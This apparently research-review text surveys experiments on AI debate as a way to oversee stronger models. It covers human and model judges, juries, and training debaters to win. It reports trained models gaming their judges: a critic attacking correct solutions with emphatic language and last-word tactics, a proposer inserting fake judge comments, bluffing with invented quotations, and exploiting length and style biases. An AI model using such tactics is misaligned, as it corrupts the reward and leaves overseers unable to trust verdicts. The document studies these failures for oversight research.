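In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues collected judgments from 507 people on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person first chose between two statements. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the second was that it paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable.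 The ban did happen. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, taking three turns each of at most 100 words, and the person chose again.

People became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy. However, the main debate group started well below chance, at 41.3%. About 53 of its 92 members were right at the end (95% interval roughly 47% to 67%), so this group's results alone can't show that people do better than chance after a debate. Its final accuracy was 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group's, with an interval from about −6 to +24 points.

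The comparison looks better when the verdicts of two other groups are added. These verdicts can be included because both groups read debates in the same way and gave them before any discussion.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
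| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Together, the debate groups started near chance and finished at 58.6% (interval roughly 53% to 64%), a real but modest gain. Their lead over consultancy is 9.9 points, but its interval still runs from about −2 to +22 because only 80 people heard a consultant.

The changes of mind are more convincing than the averages. In the main debate group, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. If the debate had only unsettled people, they would have switched at similar rates whichever statement they began with. In consultancy the rates were similar (16 of 39 who began wrong and 18 of 41 who began right), as expected when half of the consultants defend the false statement. Consultancy also raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a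 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

People's confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about their accuracy. In the two groups that didn't talk to models, judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. These high-confidence verdicts made up a little over a quarter of the judgments. A system could act on them and send the rest for review.

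Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group of 89 people a different question on the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question, but the interval includes chance. What people learned from the debate may have carried over to the new question, but a larger group would be needed to tell.

### The same debates with model judges

Before reading anything, most model judges had far more information about these topics than the people did. The table gives the results for models that judged without instructions about what to believe.

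| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall is just short of significance (p = 0.068). That model also lost almost eight points after consultancy, so it may simply be easy to talk out of a right answer.

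Position bias explains much of why debate made the small models less accurate. Each judge saw every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second, and Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. Both models mostly sided with whichever argument they read first, so debate introduced a new source of error. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant position bias in a version of the test where its prompt told it what to believe.

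Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small models were too weak to follow the arguments. The human judges fit this explanation less well, since they knew the least and still gained. They may be better than small models at weighing arguments on an unfamiliar topic. They also had the most room to improve, whereas a model that already knows the right answer can only keep it or switch to a wrong one.

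### Several judges instead of one

A panel could protect against the errors of a single judge, and Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel. They formed 72 groups of three human judges who had read the same debate and took each group's majority verdict. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

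Majority voting accounts for most of this. If three independent people are each right 58.6% of the time, the average over all the debate groups, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. Judges can vote without talking to each other, and talking did not make them more accurate. When small groups talked for three to ten minutes after a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose by about five points.

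For the model panels, the researchers wrote a belief into each judge's prompt, such as that supersonic aircraft have existed or that they never have. Most judges held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half. A panel that always sides with its initial majority should therefore be right about half the time, and the interesting question is whether a panel can reach the right verdict when most of its judges start with the false belief. The table shows panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

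| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | none held |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | none held |
| Discussion, then separate verdicts | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion until agreement | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Forcing the judges to agree gave significantly worse results than any other procedure. This is partly because about 4% of the panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

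The discussions mostly produced conformity. When judges gave separate verdicts at the end, 25.1% of those in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When judges had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. In panels with separate verdicts, minority judges gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 17.7%. That difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that right answers were easier to defend.

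Mixed panels, whose judges came from five different models and each had a different demographic description, did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges who held the minority view were also more likely to correct a wrong answer (27.8%) than to abandon a right one (11.1%). Since the models and the descriptions changed together, their effects can't be separated. Carro and colleagues also didn't test a plain vote in mixed panels, so discussion can't be compared with voting there.

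Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any procedure, as one would expect if the extra judges share the errors of the first three. For someone building a panel, a few different models that vote separately look like a better choice than many copies of one model that confer.

### How far apart can debater and judge be?

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight depends on the gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees. They measured strength by Elo rating and had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, the party game Mafia and a search for backdoors hidden in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, overseers succeeded most often in debate at the same rating gap, but succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen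 system grew stronger.

This is consistent with the Qwen results, where the weaker judge gained more from the debate than the stronger one, because Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeds, while the Qwen figures measure how much a debate adds. A judge much weaker than the debaters has a lot to gain because it does badly alone, but it may still have a low success rate because it can't follow the exchange. The smallest judges in both experiments, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, couldn't follow it and got little or nothing from the critic's or the debaters' greater knowledge.

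None of these experiments identifies the capability gap at which debate stops helping, and that gap probably differs between tasks. Elasky and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't require knowing it. Before using a critic, a developer compares its verdicts with those of the judge alone on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and reads some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, or the judge only repeats those claims, more speeches are unlikely to help.

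## Do verdicts stay reliable when debaters are pushed to win?

Debate can keep a judge reliable for longer than an unopposed model does, but so far only when the critic's length is strictly limited. In the most complete training experiment, critics limited to 150 words or fewer helped keep the judge's verdicts informative while the model learned. When the same researchers trained without a limit, the critic learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed.

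Most of the experiments in earlier sections used debaters that only followed a prompt. A judge that is reliable with these debaters may fail once developers select or train debaters to win, because selection and training reward any argument the judge accepts, including those that succeed only because the judge makes a mistake. Winning through such mistakes is judge exploitation, which many papers call judge hacking, or reward hacking when the judge's approval is the training reward.

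Suppose a debater arguing for a false answer has a 2% chance of fooling the judge with any one speech. If it drafts 100 speeches and can tell which ones the judge would accept, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding one that works. The judge is no worse than before, but its 2% error rate is now a poor predictor of how often it will be fooled. An opponent may expose the false speech, but if it is trying to win, it will look for the judge's mistakes as well.

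### How far style moves human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater can gain from style. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment.

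The altered style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Both sides used it equally often across the experiment, so the shift did not favor the correct side overall. A side that would normally win half its debates would win about 59% if it alone used the style, and about 41% if only its opponent did.

| Feature | The bias it targets | Shift toward the side using it | 95% interval |
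|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Overlooking faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Mistaking technical language for expertise | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Mistaking length for quality | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The experiment shows an effect for the features together but not for any one of them, because all four intervals include zero. It also can't show which feature is most effective.

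The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side with the altered style and moved none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore apply to debates that had already swayed an AI judge, and an ordinary long-winded speech may have less effect. But training debaters to win also favors whatever sways the judge, so this selection may make the result more relevant to optimized debaters.

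Only 30% of participants given an altered debate correctly identified the side with the altered style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have made it less persuasive, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, so asking judges to look for such evidence may be worth testing.

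In this experiment, only one side used an altered style. If both debaters used the same one, the effects might partly cancel out, or the judge might find it harder to notice the evidence. The debaters were also told to use these styles, so the experiment can't show whether they would discover them in training.

### More persuasive debaters in 2024

The early evidence on optimization was encouraging. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models. Some submitted the most persuasive of several drafts, as in the main experiment, and some also revised their speeches after criticism. The debaters then argued over hidden stories in a tournament, and the researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings. With ratings E₁ and E₂, the first debater's expected share of wins is

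1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. A 100-point lead in rating means winning 64% of the time. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. The same pattern held for other judge models, whose preferences the researchers had not used to select the speeches.

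By contrast, a more persuasive lone consultant made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argued well for right answers because of their earlier training, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, an opponent arguing for the right answer can benefit from the same selection.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained the debaters by having a model argue against itself. Judges were more accurate after this training, whereas Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt had brought no significant gain. Both projects assigned the debaters their sides and, like Khan and colleagues, used stories that the judge couldn't read.

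These results are of limited use in judging current systems. Choosing among a few drafts puts much less pressure on debaters to win than a long training run does. Khan and colleagues also had their debaters use checked quotations, and expected that without them a debater could invent a whole alternative story. They warned that training had inclined their models to honesty, so deceptive models might behave differently.

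### Choosing the best of many answers

Experiments from 2026 often measure whether the proposer's answers improve, rather than whether the verdicts are reliable. A developer who trains a model through debate may keep only the improved proposer and discard the rest of the debate. A judge can help train the proposer even if many of its verdicts are wrong, as long as it favors right answers on average.

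*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitates training by selecting among finished answers. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the answer was right. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer drew n answers from the pool and kept the one that did best with the judge. An answer ranked r from the bottom of a pool of N has the following chance of being the one kept:

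(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 answers, the judge's favorite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. With the ranking reversed, the same formula describes a critic that picks the critique most damaging to the answer. Changing n separately for the proposer and the critic shows which of them needs to be pushed to win.

The tests covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selecting answers without a critic made the judge more approving but the answers less accurate, a clear case of judge exploitation. Adding one ordinary critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also raised accuracy on the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Letting the proposer think for as many extra tokens as the debate used worked less well than debate on programming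 and puzzles, but better on the proofs.

Gould and colleagues found that selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to having a critique at all. In a follow-up comment under their post, a reader of the data attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging over many of them, and little to picking the harshest. This suggests that a critic may not need to be pushed to win. But Gould and colleagues call their result inconclusive, because noise hid small effects and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to need a better critic.

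One of their examples shows that a persuasive critique can contain a mistake. A program has to calculate the average number of steps a walker takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network, starting in the middle and moving to a random neighbor at each step. For a network with two arms of one step each, the proposer's formula gives 6. One critic tested this case, also got 6 and found no fault. Another got 4 and declared the formula wrong, which cut the judge's approval of the program from 59% to zero.

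The correct answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in the first step and returns to the middle in the second. It then needs three more steps on average to reach the other end, because half the time it goes back to the end it has already visited. The second critic had found a real counterexample but miscalculated it, and the judge still reached the right verdict. If the formula had given 5, the same miscalculation would have been an argument against a right answer.

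Selection is also done separately for each question, so it leaves out an important part of training, which is that a model can learn one trick and use it across questions.

### A critic that learned to fool the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train debaters on competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt is rewarded, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the well-rewarded ones. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution and another criticized it. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the short version, the judge decided after one critique. In the long version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again before the judge decided.

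With the weak judge, both versions of debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did, though less than training on the true answers. But in the long version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It sometimes called the solution correct in its first speech and then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, showed the same trend more slowly.

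The proposer probably kept improving while the judge got worse because the training compared each attempt with seven others on the same problem. Suppose half of the eight solutions are right and the critic is so harsh that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125, so right solutions still receive an average reward 0.075 above this, and wrong ones 0.075 below. The proposer still learns to give right answers, even though only 57.5% of the judge's verdicts are correct.

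A critic trained like this would be a poor choice for a judging pipeline, because the judge would reject four out of five right answers. A developer could still accept this if the goal were to train a better proposer.

Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution and also gave it the last word. They suggest penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They regard the gain in accuracy as an early sign, not proof, that debate is better, because their plots come from a single random seed and they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

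### Training that kept the judge reliable

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Several of these Google DeepMind researchers also worked on the 2024 experiments with Gemini judges.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on math problems similar to those in a well-known American competition, using different prompts to make it play both the proposer and the critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below this level but soon overtook the judge, so the experiment resembles a future in which people or older models supervise a stronger AI.

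In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favored the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately first, but the judge saw only their public text. The judge did not know the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

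In the baseline, the proposer's solution went straight to the judge. This is close to open consultancy. Its reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% on problems held back for testing and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered this share of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

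The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points because on many real tasks nobody has the true answers, so a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

Judge reliability, which Kenton and colleagues measured by the Matthews correlation between verdict and truth, also declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. In the baseline, which had no critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not learn to fake comments, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

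The researchers give debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak, but they call this overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison over time is also imperfect because debate's learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of its training went into writing solutions. A baseline that learned more slowly might also have taken longer to exploit the judge. Slower learning is a less natural explanation for the proposer's different habits.

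Debate also stopped improving before it matched training on true answers. When the researchers had players from nearby stages of training play against each other, the proposer improved clearly for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. For much of the run, the judge therefore faced a critic that was no longer clearly improving, and a critic that kept learning might have been harder to resist.

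### What the critic learned

One version of the critic's prompt instructed it to be an honest broker that confirms correct solutions. Another instructed it to give the strongest evidence against the proposer. After training, the critic behaved the same way with either prompt, because the reward had in effect trained it to oppose the proposer. Early on it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that were really missing but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

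Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept this because they would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt, and would even let it lie as long as the pressure produces a better proposer. But they admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, since it also relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw.

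Critics also had trouble learning to convince the judge of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions itself learned to do this reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy. This matters for the central claim of debate because a critic that can recognize the truth cannot necessarily convince a weaker judge of it.

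The team also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, inventing quotations or accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. The normal judge had not benefited from a reply. A second round thus seems worth adding mainly when the judge is weak and the critic is trying to win. The experiments in which one review produced most of the benefit did not combine these two conditions.

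In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. This was a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a prompt is easier to unlearn than an aim acquired in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough for the debaters to work together against the judge.

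### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs with no limit on speech length, the critic exploited the judge's bias toward longer speeches by making its own longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Because the judge rejected nearly every solution, the proposer had little reason to solve problems correctly, and accuracy collapsed.

For the main experiment, Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and replies, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the original solution or to private reasoning, so the critic could work as long as it liked on finding a mistake but had to explain it briefly. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the debate.

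A 150-word limit can cause the judge to miss real errors, because some take longer to explain. A critic can easily say that a museum is closed on public holidays, but it may need several pages to show why a long proof fails. The limit also guards against only one weakness, and the critic could still use capital letters and emphatic language. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

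Other simple remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. Dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse than in the baseline. In preliminary tests, debates with a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than training without a critic.

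This result seems to conflict with Gould and colleagues' finding that an ordinary critic was enough. The difference may come from the amount of pressure. Choosing the best of 20 answers gives a proposer little chance to find what an unchanging critic always misses, while a long training run gives it many chances. Wells and colleagues mention other unpublished work in which an unchanging critic did better than a trained one, so the question remains open.

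### Why the two training experiments disagree

Both experiments trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, but their settings differed in several ways. One emphasizes exploitation of the judge, while the other emphasizes reducing it.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's reach already | Room to improve in solving and criticizing |
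| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No need to shorten it |
| Critic's speech | At most 768 tokens (several hundred words) | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the longer version |
| Proposer's accuracy with a critic | Still rising | Rose, then stayed level |
| Judge's reliability with a critic | Fell sharply in the long version with the weak judge | Held up much longer than without a critic |

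Kenton and colleagues stress the difficulty of the problems. If a model can already solve most of them, its critic has few real errors to find and can gain more by attacking correct solutions. On harder problems, the critic gains more by learning to find real errors. This is plausible, but the word limit is at least as good an explanation, since their own judge became unreliable without one.

The two teams therefore agree more than their titles suggest. In both experiments, a critic rewarded only for rejections learned to attack right answers as well as wrong ones. The results differ for the proposer, which kept improving in Wells and colleagues' experiment but collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs. The experiments also used different models, problems and lengths of training, and neither team has published a run on the other's problems that changes only the word limit.

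Kenton and colleagues also found a reason to expect exploitation on other tasks. When they cut the number of training problems to a fifth, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to get the mathematics right. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that works on even a few problems could spread widely. The risk may be greater on questions of taste or value, where the judge has no calculation to check.

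### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Several judges can correct each other's random mistakes, but a trained debater looks for systematic ones. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also identifies such errors as a weakness of debate and discusses how a stronger procedure might partly reduce the problem.

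A jury is weaker when its judges make the same mistakes. If each of three judges is fooled by 10% of false speeches and their mistakes are independent, only 2.8% of those speeches fool a majority. If the same speeches fool all three, a majority is fooled by 10%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that AI judges' mistakes are often closer to shared than independent. Going from one judge to five barely changed accuracy, and mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges shared a prompt.

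Independent judges are harder to fool, but a debater that can keep trying is still likely to succeed eventually. With 50 different speeches to choose from, it would have a 99.5% chance of finding one that fools three judges with identical weaknesses, and a 76% chance of finding one that fools three independent judges. These figures don't account for the opponent, which might expose many of the false speeches.

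The debaters in Carro and colleagues' panels, described in the previous section, argued for fixed statements and had no training against the panel. The results therefore show how juries handle ordinary debates, not debates in which the debaters have been trained to win. A proper test would train debaters against a jury and then measure whether its verdicts remain accurate.
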